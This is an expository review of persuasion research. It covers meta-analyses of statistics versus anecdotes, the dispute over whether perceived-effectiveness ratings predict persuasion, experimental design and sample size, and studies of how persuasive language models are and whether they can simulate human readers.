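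A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments. It takes into account the size of each difference, unlike the count in which anecdotes won 13 of 19 comparisons. In 1997, Allen and Preiss published a meta-analysis of 16 comparisons of statistical with anecdotal (often called "narrative") evidence and concluded that statistics persuade more.

That average combines different outcomes. A message can change a belief (whether a measure would work), an attitude (whether it is a good idea) or an intention (whether to vote for it). Zebregs and colleagues separated these in a 2015 meta-analysis of 15 comparisons, some of which Allen and Preiss had also included. *Combining Anecdotal and Statistical Evidence* reports that in that analysis, statistics had more effect than anecdotes on beliefs and attitudes, but anecdotes had more effect on intentions.

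A 2020 meta-analysis of 61 papers divided the experiments by topic instead. Anecdotes persuaded more when the topic was likely to engage people emotionally, for example because it involved a severe threat, a health problem or something that affected them personally. Statistics persuaded more on other topics. Baesler's experiment is an exception, because its story about birth control lowered students' agreement even though the topic concerns health and is obviously relevant to them.

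O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed Allen and Preiss's data along with 29 other meta-analyses. They expressed the size of each difference as a correlation, r, between the version people read and how far it persuaded them. For small values, doubling r gives roughly the difference in standard deviations. Statistics had an average advantage of r = 0.044, or about 0.09 standard deviations. The 95 per cent confidence interval, from −0.051 to 0.139, includes zero, so the data don't establish any average advantage for statistics.

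In another of the 30 meta-analyses, stories have a small average advantage over non-narrative messages in general (r = 0.067). Both results can be true because non-narrative messages don't have to contain statistics.

### The case against any ranking

O'Keefe and Hoeken's main argument is about how much the results vary. A confidence interval gives the plausible range for the average effect, but a writer choosing between two forms needs to know what effect to expect next time. They therefore calculate a prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new, similar study is expected to fall 95 per cent of the time. For statistics against stories, it runs from −0.307 to 0.385, so the next experiment could find a substantial advantage for either.

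Most of the other choices look similar. The 30 meta-analyses cover 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants, and the median of their average effects is r = 0.10, equivalent to a difference of three points on an IQ scale. In 28 of the 30, the prediction interval includes both positive and negative values.

| Comparison | Studies | Average r | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical rather than narrative evidence | 16 | 0.044 | −0.307 to 0.385 |
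| Narrative rather than non-narrative message | 34 | 0.067 | −0.107 to 0.237 |
| Vivid rather than dull message | 37 | 0.150 | −0.168 to 0.440 |
| Strong rather than weak arguments | 13 | 0.190 | −0.084 to 0.437 |
| More rather than less evidence | 31 | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 |

O'Keefe and Hoeken measured only how much messages differ in persuasiveness, so none of this shows that persuasion fails. They also accept that a small difference can matter in a close election or across a very large audience.

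The effects still varied when O'Keefe and Hoeken separated them by the conditions that previous reviewers had recorded, such as the medium or the audience. Of the 93 effects they calculated for a single condition, 90 had prediction intervals that included both positive and negative values. Even the most favourable single condition typically raised the average r by only 0.06. This is a reason for caution about the 2020 finding on emotional engagement, because an average advantage for anecdotes on health topics doesn't mean that the next anecdote about health will persuade better than statistics.

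These results also help explain why earlier experiments contradicted each other. Detecting an effect of r = 0.10 with 80 per cent probability takes about 780 participants, but the median study had 161. Most studies also used only one text for each form, which O'Keefe and Hoeken compare to studying the differences between men and women by examining one man and one woman. By that standard, the experiment with 20 claims about relaxation rooms and other topics is much better evidence than the one about the cultural centre in Doetinchem.

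The best reply is that some of these categories are too loose to have a consistent effect. The category "statistics against stories" combines general claims with claims about one case, and close analogies with poor ones. The 2009 experiments found different results for those combinations, so the average would vary even if the effect of each combination was predictable. O'Keefe and Hoeken allow for this possibility, noting that reviewers tend to record conditions that are easy to code from a published report and that subtler ones might matter more.

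Their own figures partly support the reply. Disrupt-then-reframe, a sales technique in which the seller says something odd and then immediately gives a reason to buy, has the narrowest prediction interval, from 0.225 to 0.347. Two other techniques that depend on a stock phrase, telling people they are free to refuse and telling them that even a tiny donation helps, have intervals that barely extend below zero. One exception is "that's not all", in which the seller improves an offer before the customer can answer. It is just as easy to script, but its interval is from −0.198 to 0.477. These techniques are also mostly ways of getting people to agree to a request, which is different from changing what they believe.

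The reply is weaker for argument forms in realistic texts. It relies on subtle conditions such as similarity between cases, and the effect of similarity disappeared in longer texts and in the council letter. The table shows that strong arguments don't always have an advantage either, even though persuasion researchers have often chosen "strong" arguments because people in a trial run responded well to them. Some of the variation in that advantage may come from inattentive readers, for whom the Elaboration Likelihood Model predicts little difference between strong and weak arguments.

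The amount of evidence is the main exception for changing beliefs. Using more evidence has an average advantage over using less of r = 0.225, or nearly half a standard deviation, and the whole prediction interval is above zero. On these figures, a writer can be more confident about adding evidence than about choosing between a statistic and a story.

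## Whether ratings of persuasiveness predict persuasion

A health agency with ten draft adverts against smoking can rarely test each one on smokers before choosing which to broadcast. The National Communication Association, an American scholarly body, describes a small trial version of a campaign as time-consuming, expensive and highly impractical. Agencies therefore often show their drafts to members of the target audience and ask how effective the drafts seem. *Can I Influence You?* (Thomas, Masthoff and Oren, 2019) adds that other influences can hide a message's real effect in a trial. During a trial of messages about sustainable transport, for example, people may change how they travel because of the weather.

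The questions used to rate persuasiveness vary a good deal. Thomas and colleagues collected 60 items from 15 papers and developed a scale on which readers rate the quality of a message (such as whether it is accurate and trustworthy), whether it will change their own behaviour, and whether it could influence people in general. Only the quality ratings measure perceived quality in the strict sense, since the others are predictions of persuasion. Researchers have used all three kinds of rating instead of measuring persuasion.

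### Forty correlations and 151 pairs

The best-known evidence that ratings predict persuasion comes from Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. They combined 40 correlations between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude to what it recommended. The average correlation was 0.41 after correcting for measurement error, which raises the figure somewhat. They concluded that ratings are valuable for testing messages in advance, and when the actual effect is difficult or impossible to measure.

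In 2018 O'Keefe tested whether ratings of persuasiveness predict which of two messages is more persuasive. Across 151 pairs of messages from 35 studies, the message with the higher average rating was the more persuasive one in 58 per cent of pairs, which is not significantly better than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

That result is imprecise and doesn't show that ratings are worthless. Even if all 151 pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 50 to 66 per cent. The real margin is probably wider, because many of the pairs came from the same study. Ratings did better when the gap between the two messages' ratings was larger than the median gap, or statistically significant. In those pairs, the higher-rated message was more persuasive 64 to 67 per cent of the time, which is better than chance. An agency that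 relied on such a gap to choose between two adverts would still choose the less persuasive one about a third of the time.

### Differences between readers and differences between messages

A correlation of 0.41 and a success rate of 58 per cent can both be correct because they measure different things. The 0.41 is an individual-level correlation, which shows whether people who rate a message higher are also more persuaded by it. Hoeken's correlations between rated quality and acceptance were also individual-level. An agency choosing an advert needs a message-level correlation, which shows whether messages with higher average ratings persuade more on average.

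O'Keefe argued in 2020 that no individual-level correlation, however high, can substitute for a message-level one. He illustrated this with invented data for 12 people, divided into groups of four that each read one of three messages. Each pair of numbers in the table shows one reader's rating of the message, then that reader's persuasion score.

| Message | Readers' scores (rating, persuasion) | Average rating | Average persuasion |
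|---|---|---|---|
| A | (52, 48), (62, 58), (72, 68), (82, 78) | 67 | 63 |
| B | (50, 50), (60, 60), (70, 70), (80, 80) | 65 | 65 |
| C | (48, 52), (58, 62), (68, 72), (78, 82) | 63 | 67 |

People who gave higher ratings were much more persuaded (individual-level correlation 0.96). But the messages rank A, B, C on ratings and in the reverse order on persuasion, so the message-level correlation is −1.00. An agency that picked the highest-rated message would get the least persuasive one.

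The arithmetic shows how this can happen. Both scores average 65 across the 12 people. Multiplying each person's distance from 65 on rating by the same person's distance from 65 on persuasion, and adding up the results, gives 1,468. Squaring the distances and adding them up gives 1,532 for ratings and 1,532 for persuasion. The correlation is then:

r = 1,468 / √(1,532 × 1,532) ≈ 0.96

The 1,468 is the sum of 1,500 from differences between readers of the same message and −32 from differences between the messages' averages. The differences between messages lower the correlation only slightly because they are so small compared with the differences between readers.

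Real messages also differ much less than their readers do. O'Keefe and Hoeken found a median effect of r = 0.10, which means that the choice between two versions of a message typically accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in how persuaded people were. An individual-level correlation calculated from such data would provide almost no information about the messages.

*Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses* (O'Keefe, 2024) distinguishes this problem from Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship across a whole group reverses within its subgroups. In the table, by contrast, ratings and persuasion rise together both across all 12 people and among the readers of each message. The relationship reverses only when the messages' averages replace the individual scores. Statisticians use the term "atomistic fallacy" for drawing conclusions about groups from correlations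 between individuals.

O'Keefe's argument shows that the two correlations can differ, but only data can show whether they do. He cites two studies by Xu in which they did. People who felt more shame were more willing to donate to charity, but appeals that aroused more shame did not make people more willing. For ratings, O'Keefe's 2018 review reports an average message-level correlation of −0.053 across the 35 studies, which is practically zero. The figure of 58 per cent looks slightly better, probably because a study of many messages supplies many pairs but only one correlation. Any other shortcut for choosing messages, including brain recordings and scores given by a language model, also needs to be tested across messages.

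### Replies to O'Keefe

O'Keefe's 2018 review drew three published replies within the year, including one in which Cappella defended ratings as a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. An earlier experiment by Bigsby, Cappella and Seitz shows how hard it is to get the evidence O'Keefe asks for. Each participant saw four anti-smoking adverts, drawn at random from 100, and then reported any intention to quit. O'Keefe objects that this design can't compare the effects of individual adverts, because participants reported their intentions only after seeing all four. Since the adverts were assigned at random, a large enough sample could in principle separate the effects, but with 100 adverts it would have to be enormous.

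Noar, Barker and Yzer criticised the evidence in O'Keefe's review because the studies he combined had used very different rating questions, and some of the studies' design decisions may have made ratings look less accurate than they are. A review of tobacco campaigns alone found 126 different measures in 75 studies. If many such measures were poor, 58 per cent may underestimate how accurate a good scale could be. This objection is reasonable, but it needs evidence that a good scale is better at telling messages apart.

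Noar and his colleagues next published an analysis of six studies that had followed smokers over time. They found that higher ratings of anti-smoking adverts predicted later intentions to quit (r = 0.26) and actual quitting (r = 0.20). Following people over time is better than asking them everything at once, but these are again individual-level correlations, so they don't show that a better-rated advert would have made more people quit.

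Davis and Duke (2018), in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns*, appealed to the success of campaigns outside the laboratory. Davis, Duke and colleagues (2016) had already studied one such campaign, the nationwide US campaign Tips From Former Smokers, in *Perceived Effectiveness of Antismoking Ads and Association with Quit Attempts Among Smokers*. They examined whether smokers who rated its adverts higher were also more likely to try to quit, which is again a question about individuals. A campaign's success is also weak evidence for its planners' method of choosing adverts, because nobody knows how well the rejected ones would have worked. If most competent anti-smoking adverts have some effect, a campaign could succeed with adverts picked at random.

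### Whether ratings cause persuasion or follow from it

People who give messages higher ratings are more persuaded, which is puzzling if better-rated messages don't reliably persuade more. O'Keefe suggests that ratings may reflect how ready someone already is to change. A smoker who has set a date for quitting is likely to find anti-smoking adverts convincing, while a committed smoker may think them stupid. The first smoker is also more likely to have quit six months later, even if the adverts affected neither of them.

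Several studies fit this explanation. Daily smokers rated warning labels as less effective than occasional smokers did. People who had been vaccinated against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, rated messages promoting the vaccine more highly than unvaccinated people did. In both cases the difference in behaviour came before the rating, so the messages can't have caused that difference.

Dillard, Shen and Vail (2007) reached the opposite conclusion in *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, based on five small studies. In two surveys about messages meant to frighten people, with 202 and 204 participants, a statistical model in which ratings cause persuasion fit the data better than one in which persuasion causes ratings. Two more studies, which used 13 public service announcements between them, gave the same result, as did an experiment with 119 people and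 two announcements. The surveys are limited evidence about cause because they measured ratings and attitudes at the same time, so an attitude that people already held could have produced both.

Ratings and beliefs may also influence each other. A survey for The Real Cost, an American campaign against youth smoking, followed 1,128 young people through five rounds. Those who rated the adverts higher were more likely, in a later round, to hold the beliefs the campaign promoted, and those who held these beliefs were more likely to rate later adverts highly. The survey did not randomly assign participants to see particular adverts, so other differences between them may explain part of either result.

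Whether ratings cause persuasion matters to the dispute because, if they do, making a message seem more effective should make it more persuasive. Even then, the better-rated of two messages could be less persuasive, because a message can also change beliefs in ways that don't affect its ratings. For example, readers may remember a fact from a dull text long after they forget that the text was dull.

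### A randomised trial of vaping adverts

In the strongest experiment suggesting that ratings predict persuasion, Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (*Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, 2024) randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch either The Real Cost's adverts against vaping or control videos. Participants watched three videos at each of three visits over three weeks. They answered questions about their susceptibility to vaping at each of these visits and at a fourth.

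Ma and colleagues also collected two kinds of rating. Message perceptions are judgements of the advert itself, such as whether it is convincing. Effects perceptions are judgements of what the advert does to the viewer, such as whether it makes vaping less appealing. The adverts scored higher than the control videos on both at the first visit. By the fourth visit, the adolescents who had seen the adverts were less susceptible to vaping. Ratings at the first visit predicted each participant's susceptibility at all four visits.

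Ma and colleagues also estimated how much of the adverts' effect passed through each kind of rating. Effects perceptions accounted for all of it (standardised estimate −0.30) and message perceptions for only a small part (−0.04). This suggests that campaigns should ask viewers what an advert does to them instead of whether it is good. But the stronger link is not surprising, because saying that an advert makes vaping less appealing is close to reporting a change of attitude.

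A 2024 study by Simchon and colleagues used ratings to judge the persuasiveness of political messages tailored to the reader with the help of AI. *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses* criticises the study for this, and for defending that choice with individual-level correlations. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) also uses ratings to judge tailored adverts. It acknowledges O'Keefe's objection, but cites the trial by Ma and colleagues as evidence against it.

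The trial doesn't rule out the objection. It made only one comparison between messages, a set of adverts against a set of control videos, and the ratings and the effect favoured the same set. Ratings with no predictive value would agree with the effect half the time by chance. The comparison was also easier than an agency's choice between adverts, because professional adverts against vaping should beat control videos on almost any measure. To show that ratings can identify the best advert, Ma and colleagues would have had to assign different adolescents to different Real Cost adverts and compare the results.

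Measuring attitudes directly may be a better shortcut than asking people to rate persuasiveness. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared results from 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation. The relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. So an agency can learn much of what it needs by randomly assigning people to different drafts and asking for their attitudes straight afterwards, which takes each person little longer than a rating. Statistics and anecdotes may be an exception, since a 2015 meta-analysis by Zebregs and colleagues found that anecdotes did better on intentions than on beliefs.

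### Separating form from perceived quality

Researchers need to measure an argument's form, its ratings and readers' beliefs separately to find out whether the form changes belief more than its perceived quality would suggest. O'Keefe (2003) recommends defining a message variable by features of the text rather than by its effects on readers. For example, an analogy would still count as an analogy if readers didn't find the two cases similar. This avoids the circular reasoning of calling arguments strong because readers responded well to them.

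Asking people for their beliefs before and after they read makes the estimate of persuasion more precise, because much of the variation in their later answers comes from opinions they already held. But the first question can affect the result. Landrum, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging*, tested statements about scientific agreement on medicinal cannabis and asked only some participants for their attitudes beforehand. A message that 97 per cent of scientists agreed was more effective than one that cited substantial evidence when the study compared people who had read different messages, but not when it compared the same people before and after reading. People who remember their first answer may try to appear consistent with it. Researchers can check for this by leaving out the first question for a random part of the sample,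 or they can ask it days earlier.

A control group is necessary too, because beliefs can shift between two questions for reasons unrelated to the text.

The people who rate a text should not be the people whose beliefs are being measured. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (2026), an experiment on speakers who distort their opponents' views, gives two reasons. Rating a text can change how people think about it, and so change the belief that the researchers want to measure. The questions can also reveal the hypothesis, which participants may then try to confirm. The researchers therefore had 81 other people judge beforehand how accurately each text represented the opponent.

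Researchers can have one group of readers rate analogies and generalisations, choose texts of each form with equal average ratings, and randomly assign new participants to read them. If one form then changes beliefs more, the difference can't be due to average perceived quality. But if readers usually rate generalisations higher, the analogies that match them will be unusually good, and the result may not hold for ordinary analogies. Some of the chosen analogies will also have got high ratings by luck, so a second group of readers should rate the chosen texts again. Researchers would still have to assess normative quality separately.

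### Why adjusting for a later rating can mislead

If the same people report their beliefs and rate the arguments, comparing the beliefs of those who gave the same rating can produce an effect where none exists. This design is simpler, and it seems to hold perceived quality constant.

Suppose 200 people read a generalisation, 200 others read an analogy, and neither text changes anyone's mind. Each group contains 100 supporters of the claim, whose belief in it is 70 on a 100-point scale, and 100 sceptics, whose belief is 50. Both groups average 60, so comparing the averages correctly shows no difference. When the readers rate their text as strong or weak, all the supporters and half the sceptics call the generalisation strong, but only half the supporters and none of the sceptics call the analogy strong.

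| Rating after reading | Readers of the generalisation | Average belief | Readers of the analogy | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 supporters, 50 sceptics | 63.3 | 50 supporters | 70.0 |
| Weak | 50 sceptics | 50.0 | 50 supporters, 100 sceptics | 56.7 |

The analogy persuaded nobody, yet among people who gave the same rating, its readers believed the claim 6.7 points more than readers of the generalisation. Random assignment had made the two groups alike, but comparing people by a rating they gave after reading made them different. Only supporters of the claim called the analogy strong, whereas some sceptics also called the generalisation strong. A researcher could therefore mistake the gap for evidence that the analogy persuades people despite seeming weak.

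In examples like this one, where supporters give more generous ratings, the bias favours the form that readers think is worse, which would suggest that form alone persuades. Adjusting for beliefs before reading would remove the bias here, because supporters and sceptics differ in nothing else. In a real experiment, trust in experts or interest in the topic could affect both ratings and later beliefs, and researchers can't measure every such trait. When Ma and colleagues traced the adverts' effect through ratings, they had to assume that no unmeasured trait affected both the ratings and the outcome, because the study randomised which videos the adolescents saw but not how they rated them.

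Using the average rating from a separate group of readers avoids this problem. The average is the same for everyone who reads a given text, so it can't distinguish supporters from sceptics.

### How many people and how many texts

Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 2 points between two forms on a belief scale from 0 to 100. People's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a figure chosen for illustration. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is:

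n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 2² = 2,450

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. Comparing two forms takes about 5,000 people, and a control group adds to that. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting 4 points would take only about 610 people per group. Persuasion experiments have mostly been far smaller. The median in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review was 161 people. An experiment that divided that many into two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. *Toward a more powerful experimental communication science* (2025) examined 416 communication studies published between 2001 and 2023 and found that experiments comparing separate groups were generally too small.

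Measuring belief beforehand can reduce the number of people a study needs. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers removes 64 per cent of the variation in the later ones, so about 880 people per group are enough instead of 2,450.

These figures apply to two particular texts. To draw a conclusion about argument forms, researchers must also allow for differences between texts of the same form. Suppose the effects of different analogies have a standard deviation of 2 points, and so do those of different generalisations. With one text of each form, variation between texts alone gives the estimated difference a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. That is more than the 2-point difference they hope to detect, and recruiting more readers doesn't reduce it.

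Using more texts would help. On the same assumptions, an experiment would need about 31 texts of each form with 5,000 people per form, or with about 1,800 people per form if it also measured belief beforehand. If some claims are easier to argue for than others, writing both an analogy and a generalisation for each claim would further reduce the number of texts needed, because that difference would affect both forms equally.

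## Early studies of machine-written arguments, and models as judges

The first researchers to study persuasion by language models asked readers how persuasive the messages seemed, the same shortcut that health agencies took with their draft adverts.

### Ratings of machine-written messages

In 2023, Karinshak and colleagues studied pro-vaccination messages written by OpenAI's early language model GPT-3 (*Working With AI to Persuade*). *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) lists two comparisons from that study between machine-written and human-written messages, with 802 and 443 participants, both using perceived effectiveness as the outcome. In this kind of research, people might be asked, for example, whether a message offered a reason for getting a COVID vaccine that was important to them (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025,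 *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*).

Verma, Jaidka and Churina (2024), in *Auditing Counterfire*, had several models write replies to posts on ChangeMyView, a forum where people credit replies that change their view. One prompt asked for a convincing use of evidence, another for questions that would draw out the reader's opinions, and a third for fact-checking, common ground and personal or statistical evidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies got the best ratings. An automatic scorer gave its fact-checking replies the highest score, 0.81 out of 1, compared with 0.74 for its plain replies, but human raters tended to find the plain replies more logical.

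In a second test, 1,879 people ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies against human ones and preferred the human ones. Among the model's replies, the evidence-based ones ranked better on average than the questioning ones (2.56 against 2.93, where lower is better), although Verma and colleagues say people preferred the questioning style. Neither test measured beliefs, so when Verma and colleagues call the human replies more persuasive, they mean that people preferred them.

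Researchers still use ratings. In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, readers rated messages about the HPV vaccine. They rated GPT's messages higher than human-written ones on topics such as stigma and conformity, but lower on the convenience of getting vaccinated. The study describes the higher-rated messages as more persuasive, but the ratings alone can't establish that.

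### Experiments that measured attitudes

Other researchers measured what people thought after reading. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 24.4 per cent of people who had read no article agreed with a propaganda claim, compared with 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version and 47.4 per cent of those who read the original. The 19-percentage-point rise with GPT-3's version is in the share of people who agreed, so it could occur even if most people's beliefs moved only slightly, as long as many started just short of agreeing.

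In late 2022, Bai and colleagues asked 4,829 Americans how much they supported a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading a message. Some read a message by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and others read one by an ordinary person. A third group read a machine-written message that an earlier participant had chosen from a set of five. The control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing. The table shows how many points each kind of message added to support, compared with the control group.

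| Policy | Machine-written | Human-written | Machine-written, chosen from five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public smoking ban | 3.62 | 3.36 | 5.04 |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| One of four other policies | 3.15 | not tested | not tested |

Machine and human messages were about equally persuasive. Across the first two experiments, the machine-written messages that people had chosen raised support by 0.94 points more than the other machine-written messages (confidence interval −0.01 to 1.88). So people may be somewhat able to pick out the more persuasive messages, but the difference could also be chance.

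About 94 per cent of the people who read machine-written messages thought a human had written them. Readers rated the authors behind these messages as better informed and more logical than the human authors, and as telling fewer stories. The higher ratings for logic and information came with no detectable advantage in persuasion, perhaps because the human messages had other strengths that compensated.

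Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, reports that participants thought the machine-written appeals drew their power from logic and facts, and the human appeals from narrative and personal experience. But this evidence concerns how readers saw the authors and how much those readers changed their minds, and it has the same weakness as the individual-level correlations in the dispute over ratings.

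In an exploratory analysis, machine-written messages were more persuasive to people who already supported the policy. Each extra point of initial support was associated with 0.05 points more movement, so someone who started at 80 would move about 2 points more than someone who started at 40.

### Customised messages and conversations

A language model can adapt its message to the reader and answer objections, which a printed text can't do. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested whether this makes it more persuasive. In May 2024 they had GPT-4 argue against people's existing views on immigration (1,862 participants) or the role of teachers' social and political views in schools (1,819 participants).

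Argyle and colleagues randomly assigned people to a control group or one of four approaches. The model either wrote a generic message, wrote a message customised to the participant's traits and views, argued with the participant over six turns, or conducted a six-turn "motivational interview". In the interview, the model gave no new information and tried to draw out the participant's own reasons for changing position. They expected the interview to work best and the generic message least well.

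The approaches changed attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The generic message did about as well as the customised message and the argument. The interview was often the weakest and had no clear effect on attitudes to immigration. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 2 points, so customising or conversing in these ways probably doesn't add much more than that, though longer conversations or more personal information might.

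To check whether the approaches differed in what the model argued, Argyle and colleagues also had another model summarise each participant's text in one sentence. The summaries overlapped strongly across the four approaches, although the full texts did not. The experiments therefore mostly compared different ways of presenting similar arguments. Argyle and colleagues say their results fit earlier work in which the quality of the content mattered more than customisation or engagement, but the content was too similar across the approaches for their experiments to test that.

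Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, also found little difference between reading and conversation. In their study, 200 Hebrew speakers either read paragraphs by a person or GPT-4, or chatted with one or the other on Telegram. Participants changed between 18.4 and 23.6 per cent of their yes-or-no answers, depending on the group. Havin and Kleinman treat these shares as evidence of persuasion because the confidence intervals exclude zero. But a share of changed answers can't be negative, and some people change their answers when asked twice even if nobody tries to persuade them. With only 50 people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

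### Models against human persuaders

Hölbling and colleagues combined 12 comparisons of models with human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, models had an advantage of 0.02 standard deviations (Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples), with a confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. This rules out a large average advantage for either side, at least for models available before the search for studies ended in May 2025.

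Results varied a good deal around this average. In an analysis that considered model, topic and format together, results were more favourable to models in conversations than in single messages, by 0.494 standard deviations. But this analysis estimated six numbers from 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may reflect chance features of those results. When they examined format alone, they found no clear difference.

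The meta-analysis also combines ratings of messages with measures of persuasion. Two of its 12 results come from the study by Karinshak and colleagues and are ratings of vaccination messages, which Hölbling and colleagues classed as attitudes. They preferred outcomes closer to real changes in belief or behaviour, but accepted ratings where a study had nothing else.

### Switching sides and shifting in strength

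A person can become less sure of an opinion without giving it up. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, therefore use two measures of belief change. Participants place their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, where they can't choose 50. A belief switch occurs if they end up on the other side of 50. Belief shift is how far they move towards the AI's position:

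belief shift = a × (belief after − belief before)

Here a is 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. When the AI supports the claim, a reader who moves from 30 to 45 has a shift of 15 but no switch, while one who moves from 48 to 52 has a switch but a shift of only 4. Counting only switches would miss the first reader's larger change.

Wu and colleagues had 304 people judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response, then sorted the results into five categories.

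| Category | Change in belief | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | Switched to the AI's side | 21.0% |
| Reinforcement | Already agreed with the AI and became surer | 28.7% |
| Weakening | Still disagreed with the AI but became less sure | 9.0% |
| Unchanged | No movement | 22.1% |
| Deviation | Moved away from the AI's position | 19.3% |

Some of the deviation occurred because people misread which side the AI was on, which happened in about 10 per cent of cases. When Wu and colleagues recalculated deviation using the side that participants thought the AI had taken, it fell to 12.2 per cent.

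Wu and colleagues also varied the tone of the responses. The average shift was 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after very confident ones. Neutral responses also produced more changes of side than hedged ones, but confident responses had no clear advantage over hedged ones. They conclude that a confident tone can change how strongly people hold a belief without making them change sides. This is plausible but not firmly established, because a clear result for neutral responses and an unclear one for confident responses don't show that the two tones differ in their effect.

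Participants also rated how much the AI had influenced them. The ratings were about the same for neutral responses (63.1 out of 100) and confident ones (61.9), so they don't indicate a difference in how often participants changed sides.

### Belief after every turn

Measuring belief only before and after a conversation doesn't show when the belief changed. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, built PersuasionTrace, a system in which people report their belief after each message from the model. In most of the experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5 argued against a participant's view over four turns.

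Moore and colleagues sorted 84 sequences of answers into two groups. In the first group, with 44 sequences, people ended about 4 points out of 100 closer to the model's position. In the second, with 40, they ended about 44 points closer, after a large early shift that partly reversed. The overall average of about 23 points describes neither group well. However, the sorting method produces as many groups as researchers request, whatever the data, and Moore and colleagues say the groups mainly reflect how far people moved overall.

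They also had a model score each persuasive message for logos (appeals to reason), pathos (appeals to emotion) and ethos (appeals to authority). Among 32 participants, more ethos was associated with less persuasion, while logos and pathos had no clear relationship with it. The result for ethos was similar in 750 debates from an earlier study. But the appeals were not randomised in Moore's experiment, so GPT-5 may have cited authorities more often when a participant was already resisting.

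Moore and colleagues note that asking for a belief after every turn can itself affect the answers, as asking before a text can.

### Language models as substitute readers

Recruiting thousands of readers is expensive, so some researchers use language models to stand in for them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this with 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's view and the other had not. Eight models played the role of the poster and labelled each reply according to whether it had changed the poster's view.

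Chen and colleagues compared the models' answers with the posters' using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Because half of the replies had succeeded, a model that ignored the text would agree with the posters half the time, however often it said yes. The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with them 58.9 per cent of the time:

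κ = (0.589 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.178

The worst, GPT-4o-mini, agreed about 54 per cent of the time (a kappa of 0.079). Both count as only slight agreement by the usual convention.

The test is hard because the model must predict one particular person's decision while knowing only a single post by that person. Human readers might not do much better, but Chen and colleagues didn't test any. Some of the "unsuccessful" replies may also have helped change a poster's mind later in the discussion. Even so, the models agreed with one another much more than with the posters, so they seem to share a way of judging that differs from people's.

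The next table shows which features were associated with success. A ratio above 1 means that replies with more of a feature had higher odds of changing the poster's view, or of a model classifying them as having done so.

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other pages | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Words that are not in the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
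| Definite words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not clear) |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (not clear) | 0.90 |
| Bullet points and other formatting | 1.06 (not clear) | 1.05 |

People and models both favoured longer replies with links. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in something new, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the post. Chen and colleagues also describe models as more responsive to formatting, but the ratios for people and models are almost the same.

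Replies that appealed only to emotion succeeded with 41.7 per cent of posters, but models accepted only 24.3 per cent of these replies. The figure for people is imprecise because there were only about 60 such replies, or 1 per cent of the total. Models also gave more weight than people did to replies that combined credibility with other appeals.

Models were harder to persuade when asked to predict the poster's reaction than when asked to play the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, wrongly accepted unsuccessful replies in 37.6 per cent of all its judgements when it played the poster, but in only 8.6 per cent when it predicted the reaction. The same argument could therefore seem more or less persuasive depending on the instructions.

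Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had much more information about their human readers in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on three topics before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. Six models then imitated each person, using that person's starting opinion, demographic details and personality scores. Five of the six showed no clear overall bias towards one side in their final opinions. They changed their opinions more often than people did, but usually by less. When the models also had to guess the starting opinions, all six failed to reproduce the final ones.

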